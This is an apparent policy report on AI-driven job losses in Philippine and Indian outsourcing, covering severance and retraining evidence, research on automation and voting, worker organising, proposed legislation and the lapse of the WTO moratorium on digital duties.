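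Capability centres could replace the export income with fewer people. They earn $32,300 per worker, so about 310,000 new workers would bring in as much as 500,000 did in contact centres. That would solve the foreign-exchange problem, but 190,000 people would still need other work. The new jobs might also go to accountants and programmers instead of former call-centre workers. In The Straits Times, Punongbayan sees an opportunity in complex support, financial analysis and healthcare administration, but says these require specialist knowledge. He argues that employers will have to pay for apprenticeships if AI takes over the simple tasks on which recruits used to learn.

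The central bank expects outsourcing revenue to grow by about 4% in both 2026 and 2027, Daily Guardian's *BSP sees gradual external sector adjustment* reports. The bank says skills shortages and an uneven adjustment to AI are already holding back the industry's income.

Some workers would go abroad, as millions of Filipinos have done. This would help their families more than the balance of payments. If 100,000 former outsourcing workers left and each sent home $5,000 a year, their remittances would replace $500 million, or a twentieth, of the lost exports. AI may also be reducing demand for office staff in the countries they move to, so many would have to take jobs that need someone on site, such as care or hotel work.

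### Severance pay and unemployment insurance

Under Philippine law, an employer that dismisses workers because of "labor-saving devices" owes them a month's pay for each year of service, with a minimum of one month. If it dismisses them to prevent losses, for instance after a client leaves, it generally owes half as much per year, which gives employers a reason to cite a lost client instead of automation. Call-centre workers change employers often, so many would get only a month or two of pay.

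The Philippine Social Security System pays unemployment benefits of half a worker's insured salary for at most two months. To qualify, a worker must have lost the job involuntarily and made at least 36 monthly contributions, including 12 in the previous 18 months. Someone in their first office job may not have contributed for long enough. A worker on floating status is still legally employed, so they would not normally qualify, even after months without pay.

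India's Employees' State Insurance can pay unemployed members part of their wages for a limited time. Most software staff are excluded because they earn more than its long-standing ceiling of 21,000 rupees a month, though beginners in call centres may qualify. Under the labour code that took effect in November 2025, employers must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker they make redundant, and the money goes to the worker. That might be enough for a short online course, but not to retrain for a new profession.

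### How well retraining works

The best-studied retraining programme is America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and extended unemployment benefits while people studied. In a 2012 evaluation for the US Labor Department, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates compared participants with similar unemployed workers over four years. The participants earned less, partly because they spent so long in training, and the evaluators estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

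A later study by the economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) was more favourable. It compared similar workers who got different decisions largely by luck, because some government investigators approved more applications than others. Workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years. By the end of the decade they no longer earned more per year, perhaps because their new skills had gone out of date too. Hyman's method is better at separating the effect of the programme from the kind of people who apply, so the earlier evaluation was probably too pessimistic. The programme stopped accepting new applications in 2022.

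Another part of the programme paid some workers over 50 up to half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that this wage insurance got people back to work sooner, raised their total earnings and probably paid for itself. It could suit call-centre workers who can find another job but not at the same pay. But it requires reliable records of both wages, which would exclude people who move into informal work.

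Training has had weaker results in developing countries. David McKenzie (2017), an economist at the World Bank, reviewed experiments in these countries and found that vocational training got about two extra people into work for every 100 who were offered it. At that rate, offering training to all 500,000 workers would put about 10,000 more of them in jobs. Call-centre workers might do better, because most people in these experiments had less education and experience, but only if employers have jobs to fill.

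American programmes that train people for particular employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found that several raised earnings by more than a tenth. The successful ones screened applicants carefully and taught skills that local employers had asked for, so they would be hard to expand to hundreds of thousands of people. Punongbayan similarly wants the Philippine government to pay for training only where employers have shown a need for it, and to judge courses by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more.

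Philippine programmes focus mainly on teaching people to work with AI. IBPAP lists an AI academy in Cebu, a programme with the education department called Byte the Gap, and Project UNLAD, which it runs with the national training agency and the technology ministry. They are free for employees, but IBPAP's announcement gives no results for jobs or pay. These courses may help someone keep a job at a call centre that adopts AI assistance. They are less useful to a worker whose client has closed the account, who needs an income while training and an employer that is hiring afterwards.

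## How job losses from trade and automation have changed voting

In the United States and western Europe, places that lost jobs to imports or robots have tended to move towards the nationalist right. The shifts were mostly a percentage point or two, which is enough to decide a close election but too small to explain the rise of nationalist politics on its own. Nearly all the lost jobs in these studies were in factories, and researchers have studied poorer democracies much less.

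### Chinese imports and American elections

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares elections in parts of the United States that were more and less exposed to Chinese imports. Congressional districts often cross labour-market boundaries, so the study divides the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of one county that lies in one district.

The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Each figure is the extra change in the more exposed place, from 2002 to 2010 unless the row gives other years.

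| | Extra change in the exposed place |
|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable-news audience, 2004–2012 | +5 points |
| Donations from the most left-wing third of donors | +35% |
| Donations from the middle third | +12% (not significant) |
| Donations from the most right-wing third | +23% |
| Turnout of registered voters | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of the vote for Congress | –0.5 points (not significant) |
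| Chance that a Republican won the seat | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 points |

Republicans seem to have won more seats without winning more votes because they gained in competitive districts and lost ground in safe ones, where a few points don't change who wins. Several of these estimates are barely statistically significant or fall just short, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

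Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic whites, while liberal Democrats gained in the others. By 2016, the more exposed places in this second group were 21.5 percentage points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats did worse in both groups.

Imports had no visible effect on which party won seats until 2010, when the surge was nearly over and the Tea Party, a conservative movement, was running candidates across the country. Voters may have been unhappy for years before anyone offered them a new way to express it.

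### Brexit and the radical right in Europe

Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%. Every region faced the same choice in the referendum, which makes regions easier to compare. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) measured each region's exposure to three decades of growth in Chinese imports. The leave vote was about two percentage points higher in a region whose exposure was one standard deviation greater.

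Neither the number of immigrants in a region nor the number arriving predicted support for Leave. In a later version of the study, Colantone and Stanig found that immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU were an exception. People's attitudes to immigration did predict their vote, but those attitudes were more closely related to the import shock than to actual immigration. *Not so far east*, a replication of the study, confirmed the effect of Chinese imports and found that imports from central and eastern Europe appeared to matter even more.

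In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Colantone and Stanig also studied 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Chinese imports raised radical-right parties' share of the vote, which averaged about 5%, by between one and two percentage points. Other parties' voters also moved to the right.

### Robots

People who have lost from automation are harder to identify, because their current jobs may not show it. A former machinist, for example, may now deliver parcels, a job that robots do not threaten. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread. They combined those estimates with how easy each occupation was to automate and how fast the country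 was adopting robots.

People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right. This was still true after adjusting for nativism, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation.

*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared 3,108 US counties by how many robots local industries had added per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, and how much the Republican share of the vote had changed between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. In the paper's preferred estimate, one extra robot per thousand workers added 1.3 percentage points to Donald Trump's share. A fairly exposed county had added about 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than a fairly sheltered one, which raised his share by 0.9 points, almost the same as the effect of Chinese imports.

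The preferred estimate, 1.3 points per robot, predicts each area's exposure from its industries in 1980 so that recent local troubles do not distort the result. A simpler comparison with the same adjustments gives 0.5 points per robot.

This difference matters for the paper's best-known claim, that Hillary Clinton would have won if robots had hardly spread. Frey and colleagues calculate that she would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if robot exposure had grown 95% less, with a margin of 0.01% of the vote in Pennsylvania. When their results are scaled down to the smaller estimate, only Michigan changes hands and Trump still wins.

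Autor and colleagues similarly calculate that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both calculations could be right, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so any cause that moved one voter in a hundred could have changed the result.

### Why voters moved right

Many people who lost income voted for right-wing parties that did not promise higher benefits, although one would expect them to support parties that did. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, describes this as a puzzle and considers whether these voters were reacting to the loss of something money could not replace.

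Lost income is still part of the explanation. In *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier paper by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, people more exposed to robots described their economic situation as worse. But Colantone and Stanig found that British voters responded to the state of their region's economy whether or not they were doing badly themselves. A factory closure could therefore change the votes of many people who never worked there.

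The evidence on status is weaker. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and sorted workers by whether they mainly valued their job for pay, purpose, company or prestige. Among those who expected AI to severely harm jobs in their industry, people who valued purpose or company were more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics than people who valued pay. The difference was small: their pessimism was about 0.97 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.84 for people who valued pay. Some people may also be pessimistic about both jobs and politics because they are pessimistic in general. Anelli and colleagues' adjustments show that robots also affected votes in ways that fear of losing status did not explain.

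Distrust of government also seems to matter. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. But anger at whoever is in power cannot explain the whole shift. In 2008, when a Republican was president, the American counties that faced the most Chinese competition still moved towards the Republican candidate.

Autor and colleagues suggest that hard times also make people compete for public money, or identify more strongly with their own ethnic group, and that politicians exploit this. White and minority areas reacted in opposite ways, which fits both ideas. The left may also have lost votes because unions weakened. Anelli and his co-authors found that union membership fell in European regions exposed to robots, because jobs moved to industries that had never had many union members.

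### Who gets the blame

Voters react differently when companies replace workers with machines than when they replace them with people abroad. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik asked Americans what the government should do about a factory that was about to lose jobs, and varied the reason for the losses. People were much more likely to want import barriers when the reason was trade, especially with a poor country, than when it was new technology.

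A Spanish study, *Automation versus openness*, had similar results. People were more willing to let the government stop a company from replacing its workers with foreigners than with robots. They did not want more redistribution when robots were responsible, nor did they think the laid-off workers deserved more help.

Voters may blame foreigners for jobs lost to automation. The political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) found that Americans tended to blame trade rather than automation for the loss of factory jobs, and argued that this mistake made them more hostile to trade. Political scientist Nicole Wu used a large American election survey from 2016 to show that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose trade agreements and want less immigration. Her later experiment, *Restrict Foreigners, Not Robots*, found that reactions to a warning about automation differed by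 party, with Republicans more inclined to respond by supporting restrictions on foreigners.

Many people know that automation eliminates jobs. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of Americans who were out of work but able to work said that technology replacing jobs was one reason, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. People may still resent technology less than offshoring because no foreigner gains from it and because it seems inevitable.

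Correcting the mistake can change people's views. In an experiment by Ladreit, a researcher at Bocconi University, Americans who learned that automation had caused job losses became less likely to support nationalist policies. They became more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own, and most thought companies were justified in automating.

These two findings are compatible. A warning about automation that is unclear about what caused the job losses may turn some people against foreigners, while a clear explanation that machines replaced workers makes nationalist policies look less useful. Outside an experiment, though, voters mostly hear about the cause from politicians and employers, who may prefer to blame someone else.

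### Experiments that name AI

So far, voters also seem to object less to AI than to offshoring. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed the number of jobs and the price of goods. People viewed AI at least as favourably as offshoring for every combination of job and price changes. A summary of the study, *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*, points to an emerging split between the American parties.

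Politicians may also gain less by promising to protect workers from automation than by promising to protect them from offshoring. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) tested such promises in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* and found that automation did not draw voters to protective candidates the way offshoring did.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. Everyone could then support one of three real petitions on Change.org.

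Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also reduced support for the more extreme petitions, because people who started out hopeful about AI reacted more to bad news, and pessimists reacted more to good news. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed a petition, and just over half of those who signed chose the balanced one.

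Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from campaigning on AI. That may no longer hold, since AI agents in 2024 were much less capable and few people knew anyone who had lost a job to one. Warning workers about their own jobs may also have a different effect from a general speech. In a 2025 experiment they describe, workers watched a video of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. They became more supportive of taxing automation and regulating AI, but not of ordinary redistribution.

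Fear of AI does not yet predict how people vote. Jacobs found no significant link, across all four countries, between expecting AI to take one's job and planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party. He works at both Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. A Canadian survey by the Public Policy Forum, a think tank, linked fear of losing one's job to populist and nativist views but not clearly to party choice.

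Parties could still create that link. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey in which Americans' and Canadians' beliefs about who gains and loses from AI were already correlated with their politics. The lack of a link today is also weak evidence of what would happen after large job losses, because the surveys measure only fear. The trade studies measured actual job losses, which took years to change who sat in Congress.

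### Whether compensation changes votes

Cutting benefits can make the political reaction much worse. From 2010 the British government cut welfare spending, which cost the average working-age adult around £450 a year. The loss was more than £900 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and under £200 in the City of London. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, rose most among the people and places that lost the most. He estimated that Remain could have won the Brexit referendum without the cuts.

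Helping workers who lose their jobs may reduce the political reaction. Yotam Margalit (2011) found that in the 2004 American presidential election, job losses from foreign competition, especially from offshoring, reduced President George W. Bush's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The programme paid so little that money alone probably does not explain this. Workers may have valued official recognition of their loss, or the counties that secured more approvals may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions.

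General welfare spending seems to have worked less well. Jacobs cites Jane Gingrich (2019), who found that generous benefits did not seem to protect governments from a backlash against automation. Voters may punish a government for taking money away more than they reward it for a safety net they already expected. If so, a government that expects job losses would do better to prepare help for the people affected than to rely on its existing benefits.

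Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition had ruined whole industrial districts, whereas companies that adopt robots tend to prosper and can pay for redistribution. That redistribution works only if the companies are in the same country as the workers who lose their jobs. When an American bank replaces its Philippine call centre with an AI agent, the bank and the AI company keep the savings, and the Philippine government can tax very little of them.

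### Evidence from Brazil and Mexico

Brazil's tariff cuts in the early 1990s moved voters away from the left, although a right-wing government had made the cuts and the left had opposed them. Pedro Ogeda, Emanuel Ornelas and Rodrigo Soares found that left-wing presidential candidates permanently lost vote share in the regions with the largest cuts, relative to other regions. Unions also shrank in those regions, and only parties with historical ties to unions lost votes. This is probably the closest match in a developing country to the American and European results.

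Whether men or women lose their jobs may also matter. Laura Barros and Manuel Santos Silva studied Brazil's recession before the 2018 election of Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist. He did better in regions where men had lost more jobs, and worse where women had. Women probably still hold most outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, so job losses there might not help a politician like Bolsonaro.

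Job losses can affect violent crime as well as voting. Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea (2018) found that about five years after Brazil's tariff cuts, the murder rate had risen by nearly half in hard-hit regions relative to lightly hit ones. The gap later disappeared. In Mexico, Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2019) found that factory job losses from Chinese competition increased drug violence, mainly in places where men lost work and trafficking gangs were already present. A similar rise in violence seems less likely among former call-centre workers, who are better educated and mostly women.

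This is very little evidence for predicting an election in Manila or Bengaluru. It comes from two Latin American countries and concerns factory workers. The Brazilian voting studies don't contradict each other, but only because they cover different shocks.

### What could carry over to Manila, Cebu and Bengaluru

The finding that voters care about the local economy is the most likely to apply elsewhere, because it does not depend on any particular party. It would matter a great deal in the Philippines, where even losing 500,000 outsourcing jobs and the local jobs they support would put only 1–2% of the roughly 68 million registered voters out of work. A national effect would therefore require parents, landlords and shopkeepers to change their votes too. In Cebu, the people who lost work would make up a larger share of voters.

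Job losses in outsourced service work could also lower trust in government, but voters may have trouble acting on their distrust. Philippine presidents are limited to one six-year term, so voters can punish only a president's chosen successor or local officials. Many technology workers in Bengaluru come from other states, and those still registered to vote in their home states cannot vote in the city's elections.

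An American who loses a job to imports can vote for a tariff, but a Philippine tariff would not bring back an American client. Filipino workers may not know why they lost their jobs, since an employer can save on severance pay by citing a lost client instead of automation. They might blame the client, the outsourcing firm, American politicians or their own government, perhaps depending on who explains the loss first.

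The move to the radical right depends much more on western politics. It required parties that already opposed trade and immigration, and in the United States it followed a racial divide between the two main parties. Philippine politicians often change parties, and many voters choose a person or a family rather than a party. India has a strong nationalist party, but it has led the national government since 2014, so voters angry about lost jobs could just as easily turn against it. Outsourcing workers also depend on foreign customers, so they have less reason than laid-off steelworkers to want a more closed economy.

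They also differ in age and education from the voters in most of these studies. In Jacobs's survey, graduates were much less likely than others to support right-wing or populist parties. Many of those affected could be students who never get a first job. They would have no former employer to protest against and no union to organise them, though they might still vote against a government that promised them office work.

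## Political responses in countries that sell outsourced services

Outsourcing workers in the Philippines and India have begun to organise against job losses, but their groups are small and have won little so far. Both governments are encouraging companies to use AI. The governments fear losing contracts to rival countries if they restrict it, and they have little influence over the foreign clients who decide where the work goes.

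### Worker groups in the Philippines

The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN) campaigns for call-centre workers, most of whom have no union. One of its vice-presidents, John Kyle Enero, says the group has documented AI projects that put workers on floating status (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*). Enero objects to companies using AI to justify cutting costs, not to the technology itself. He also says training does not protect workers, because employers respond with higher targets and no extra pay.

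In August 2026 Enero lost his job at an outsourcing company. *BPO worker’s dismissal as retaliation for labor organizing* (Ecaldre, 2026) describes this as punishment for his union work.

A second group, BPO Employees Solidarity, threatened in late November to call a national work stoppage over AI, the "National Day to Disconnect". The threat followed account closures and restructuring at the outsourcing company TaskUs that reportedly affected more than 1,000 regular employees (Ayeng, 2026, *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved*). The group wants employers to consult workers before automating, and it wants income support, retraining and job-search help for displaced workers. It also wants foreign clients to share legal liability when an outsourcing firm violates workers' rights. This last demand is the most ambitious, because the client usually makes the decision to cut jobs.

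The threatened stoppage is the clearest case so far of Philippine outsourcing workers naming AI as the reason for industrial action. In the disputes at Wipro and TTEC, the stated reasons were poor performance and a lost client. AI does not yet seem to have been the deciding issue in any strike or labour ruling in either country.

A national stoppage would be hard to carry out. The group expected just over 100 people at its first assembly, in an industry of 1.9 million workers. Philippine law allows strikes only over a bargaining deadlock or an unfair labour practice, and a union has to give notice first. Workers who stayed away without a lawful strike would risk discipline.

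### Bills in the Philippine Congress

Philippine legislators have proposed protections for outsourcing workers for years. Senator Ramon Bong Revilla Jr. filed the *Magna Carta for BPO Workers Act of 2019* (2019) in August 2019, and a House member filed another bill in 2023. Neither became law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters had to start again in 2025.

The table lists the current proposals, none of which seems to have passed either chamber. The details come from the Philippine legal-aid group SALIGAN (2026), UNTV News' *Senate move to bolster safeguards for BPO workforce* (2026), Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026) and Guanzon.

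| Proposal | Main provisions | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO Workers Protection Act (House), which merges five bills, including the Magna Carta for BPO Workers | Six-month limit on floating status; regular status after probation; limits on electronic monitoring | Draft, April 2026 | SALIGAN |
| Senate Bill 1493, similar to the original Magna Carta | Higher entry-level pay, job security, safety rules during disasters | Committee hearing, January 2026 | UNTV News |
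| Senate Bill 2563, on dismissals because of AI | Retraining first, six months' notice, higher separation pay | Filed; reported November 2026 | Newsbytes.PH |
| No to Floating Status Bill | Restrictions on floating status | BIEN lobbied for it in October 2026 | Guanzon |
| Resolution on AI in outsourcing companies | An investigation, including workers' say in decisions about AI | Proposed, November 2026 | Guanzon |

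According to BusinessWorld, BIEN's secretary-general, Renso Bajala, warned that Congress might delay or weaken the Magna Carta. The House draft does weaken it, dropping the original bill's entry-level salary of 36,000 pesos a month and its ban on "red-tagging", the practice of labelling union members as communists or terrorists. The draft's six-month limit on floating status, or temporary suspension from work, is already law. SALIGAN also wants employers to send suspended workers monthly updates on vacancies and to pay 12% interest on back wages after an unjust dismissal.

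The higher salary would help people who kept their jobs but make automation more attractive. If a beginner now earns 20,000 pesos a month, the increase would cost about 192,000 pesos a year, or $3,050. If the outsourcing firm passed all of it on to the client, each position would cost the client 15% more, and the $4 contact in the earlier example would cost about $4.60. An AI agent would then pay for itself by resolving 35% of contacts, down from 40%.

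Senate Bill 2563, filed by Senator Erwin Tulfo, deals with AI most directly. To dismiss workers because of AI, an employer would have to show that it was adopting the technology in good faith and for a valid economic reason, had no alternative to the dismissals, and had chosen the affected workers fairly. Current law requires only a month's notice.

The bill may still miss most of the jobs that AI eliminates. It covers dismissals that result from installing AI, but often the foreign client installs the AI agent and the Philippine employer loses the account. Requiring higher severance pay only for AI dismissals would give employers even more reason to blame a lost client. The bill also doesn't help people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

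### Industry lobbying and government training

IBPAP has had more success in Congress than the workers. It lobbied for outsourcing firms to keep their tax breaks while employees worked from home, and a 2024 law lets firms in the economic zones keep them with up to half of their staff working remotely. When Senate Bill 1493 was introduced, IBPAP said it was reviewing the bill, and the labour secretary, Bienvenido Laguesma, referred it to a technical committee, according to BusinessWorld.

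The association's goals have also moved away from the workers'. Its outgoing president, Jack Madrid, says the strategy has shifted from adding staff to developing AI skills and more valuable services (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). IBPAP expects revenue per worker to become an important measure of competitiveness, and an industry can do well by that measure while employing fewer people.

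The government supports the same strategy and runs AI courses with IBPAP. Claire Castro, the president's press officer, said in November that retraining was the key to dealing with job losses from AI, Ayeng reports.

### Unions and governments in India

India's IT unions are also small, although the industry is much larger. After Tata Consultancy Services announced about 12,000 job cuts in July 2025, the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate, a union from Pune, complained to the national labour ministry, and the Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union complained to its state's labour department. The company had not blamed AI for the cuts, so the complaints were not officially about AI. The unions also have few legal means to challenge layoffs, because the rule requiring large factories to get government permission for mass layoffs does not cover office employers.

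Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, has tried to attract employers by regulating them lightly. In 2024 it extended IT companies' exemption from a law requiring written rules on working conditions and discipline. The union opposed this, and in 2025 it fought a plan for 12-hour working days, arguing that companies could replace three shifts with two and dismiss a third of their staff. The state wants 500 new capability centres and 350,000 new jobs in them by 2029. It has also surveyed companies about AI's effect on their workforces and runs a large training programme, but it has not restricted AI.

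India's national policy is similar. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), pays for computing power, start-ups and training. In the February 2026 budget, the government promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. It also set up a committee on services and employment, which will study how AI affects jobs.

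### Why governments promote AI instead of restricting it

A ban on AI agents in Philippine call centres would not stop clients from using the agents elsewhere. In the earlier example with a 70% resolution rate, a client could save 30% by moving from an all-human service in Manila to one in Colombia, where an AI agent would take calls first and equally cheap workers would handle the rest. The client could also run the agent in the United States and send Manila only the calls the agent failed to resolve. The Philippines would then lose as much work as it would have without a ban.

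Governments that promote AI might keep some of the remaining work in their countries. Clients will probably prefer outsourcing firms that can run AI agents and handle the difficult cases, and a country with many such firms could take business from its rivals. But every selling country can train its workers to do this, and training does not increase the number of calls that need a person. All of these countries could therefore end up with fewer jobs, even though the policy makes sense for each of them.

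Training also suits politicians because it produces graduates and publicity within the year, while a restriction would upset employers immediately and save jobs that nobody could count. The forecasts that might justify stronger action are also not very convincing. For example, Inquirer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), an opinion article, still relies on the ILO's 2016 estimate of 89%.

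### The WTO moratorium on digital duties

In May 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, covered most of the next 28 years, and members usually renewed it every two years. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that it was a political commitment, so members could not enforce it through the WTO's dispute system.

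Members never agreed on what the promise covered. Under the narrowest reading, a country could not tax the signal that carries a film but could tax the film itself. Under a broader reading, the promise also covered digital versions of physical goods, such as films, books and software. The United States and many other countries hold that the promise covered everything sent electronically, including services. An AI agent that answers customers from a data centre abroad would clearly be covered only under this last reading.

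When a Philippine bank replaces its own call-centre staff with an American AI agent, the Philippines starts importing a service that its own people used to provide. A duty on that import could slow the change, raise money for the workers or protect a Philippine competitor. But when an American bank replaces its Philippine call centre with an AI agent, it can buy the agent from another American company. The Philippines then loses an export and has no import on which to charge a duty.

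A duty on imported AI services would fall partly on Philippine outsourcing firms, which buy foreign AI to stay competitive. If they imported $1 billion of these services a year, a 10% duty would raise $100 million, or 1% of the $10 billion in exports that the country would lose if 500,000 jobs disappeared. The duty would also give clients another reason to buy the AI themselves.

India and the Philippines may have more to lose than to gain from customs duties on electronic transmissions, because they deliver outsourced work to other countries electronically. If the World Trade Organization (WTO) moratorium on these duties covered services, it protected Philippine call-center services and Indian software from foreign duties. The European Union argues that customs duties do not apply to services anyway, but this is not explicit in any WTO rule.

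The Philippines seems to have seen it that way. Its trade department, the DTI, supported extending the moratorium before the WTO's 2024 conference. India was more reluctant. In The Wire, the trade analyst Ajay Srivastava writes that India and other developing countries opposed a long extension because it would lock in lost revenue and limit their policy choices. Many poorer countries rely heavily on customs duties, partly because they find it hard to tax profits and consumption. But Jose notes that some economic models predict little revenue from digital duties and larger losses from higher prices.

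### What happened at the March 2026 conference

The World Trade Organization (WTO) moratorium on digital duties was due to expire in March 2026 unless members renewed it at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States wanted a permanent ban but offered to accept an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only the usual two-year extension. WTO decisions need consensus, so the moratorium lapsed.

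According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members agreed to the American proposal to extend the moratorium, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The WTO has 166 members, so India must have accepted the extension despite its earlier objections. Srivastava blames the United States for refusing a routine renewal. He also reports that Brazil linked the issue to stalled talks on agriculture, so the moratorium lapsed for reasons other than a wish to protect workers from AI.

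Türkiye has since dropped its objection, leaving Brazil as the only country objecting by September, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*. The WTO's General Council made no decision on the moratorium when it met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The United States, the European Union and 23 other World Trade Organization members have promised not to charge one another digital duties. The group includes Malaysia and Costa Rica, which compete for outsourcing contracts, but not India or the Philippines. A separate e-commerce agreement among 66 members contains a similar promise and will take effect once 45 of them ratify it, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026).

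Few countries are likely to introduce duties soon. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the legal framework takes time to set up and that many countries have already agreed not to impose such duties in other agreements. Customs officers would also have to decide when an AI conversation enters a country, what it is worth and where it came from. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff category for digital goods. It set the rate at zero and has since promised the United States that it will abolish the category.

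### Taxes, data rules and AI summits

India has already tried taxing foreign technology companies, with a 6% levy on online advertising in 2016 and a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in 2020. After the United States threatened retaliation, India abolished the levy on sellers in 2024 and the levy on advertising in April 2025. Jose cites an analysis of nine recent American tariff deals, in which the United States obtained promises on digital trade by threatening higher duties on other products. India and the Philippines are especially exposed to such threats because the United States is the largest buyer of their services.

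The Philippines has charged 12% value-added tax on foreign digital services since June 2025. The tax is easier to defend because Philippine companies pay it too. But it applies only to services used in the Philippines, so it does not cover an AI agent that serves customers in Texas.

Both countries wrote their privacy laws to help outsourcing, exempting much of the foreign customer data that their companies process. They could instead regulate the use of workers' conversations to train AI, for example by requiring consent or payment. The assistant in the American study was trained partly on Filipino workers' chats. However, clients usually control the recordings and could send new work to a country without such a law.

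India can try this more easily because it is also one of the largest markets for AI. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed that AI companies pay royalties for training on copyrighted work. AI companies may accept such a rule to keep access to Indian users, but an outsourcing client that wants only cheap labour can leave. The Philippines has less bargaining power because its market is much smaller.

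India also has some influence over international rules. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where dozens of countries endorsed a declaration and a set of principles on retraining, both voluntary. At the WTO, India alone has blocked the addition of an investment agreement that has 129 participants, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. It has since proposed conditions for agreements among groups of members, which might mean it is becoming more flexible (Trade β Blog, *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals*, 2026). However, India's power to block rules it dislikes does not let it force foreign companies, such as American banks, to keep their call centres there.

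The selling countries would have more influence if they acted together. They could all require clients to give six months' notice before closing a large account, so that no country lost business by asking for it. But they compete for the same contracts, and any country that stayed out could advertise easier terms. The Philippines chairs the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN in 2026, but BPO Employees Solidarity says the bloc's planned digital economy agreement has no enforceable protection against displacement by AI. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that both countries are preparing to resist American plans to restrict offshoring, which may also seem more urgent to them.

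### What could make anger grow

Workers who lose their jobs on the same day can organise more easily than people who are never hired, because they know one another, share a grievance and can name the company responsible. At TaskUs, about 1,000 affected workers were enough to prompt a threat of a national stoppage. On the middle path to 2030, Philippine outsourcing firms would hire about 175,000 fewer newcomers in 2027 than in 2025, but each applicant would see only an ordinary rejection. Parents and colleges might be the first to notice, when graduates of courses that used to lead to call centre jobs can't find work.

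The political response could depend heavily on the timing of the next Philippine presidential election, in May 2028. On the middle path, the industry would have shrunk only slightly by then, and candidates could ignore the issue or promise more training. On the fast path, it would have lost about 350,000 jobs in the year before the vote, many of them as client accounts closed in Manila and Cebu. Candidates usually have to register in October of the previous year, so job losses in early 2028 could change what they promise but not who is running.

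Some politicians are well placed to take up the issue. Senator Raffy Tulfo, who filed Senate Bill 1493 and chairs the labour committee, is Erwin Tulfo's brother. Both became famous as broadcasters by confronting employers and officials on behalf of people with complaints. That approach would suit a mass suspension at a call centre, with unpaid workers and a foreign client, much better than a fall in vacancies.

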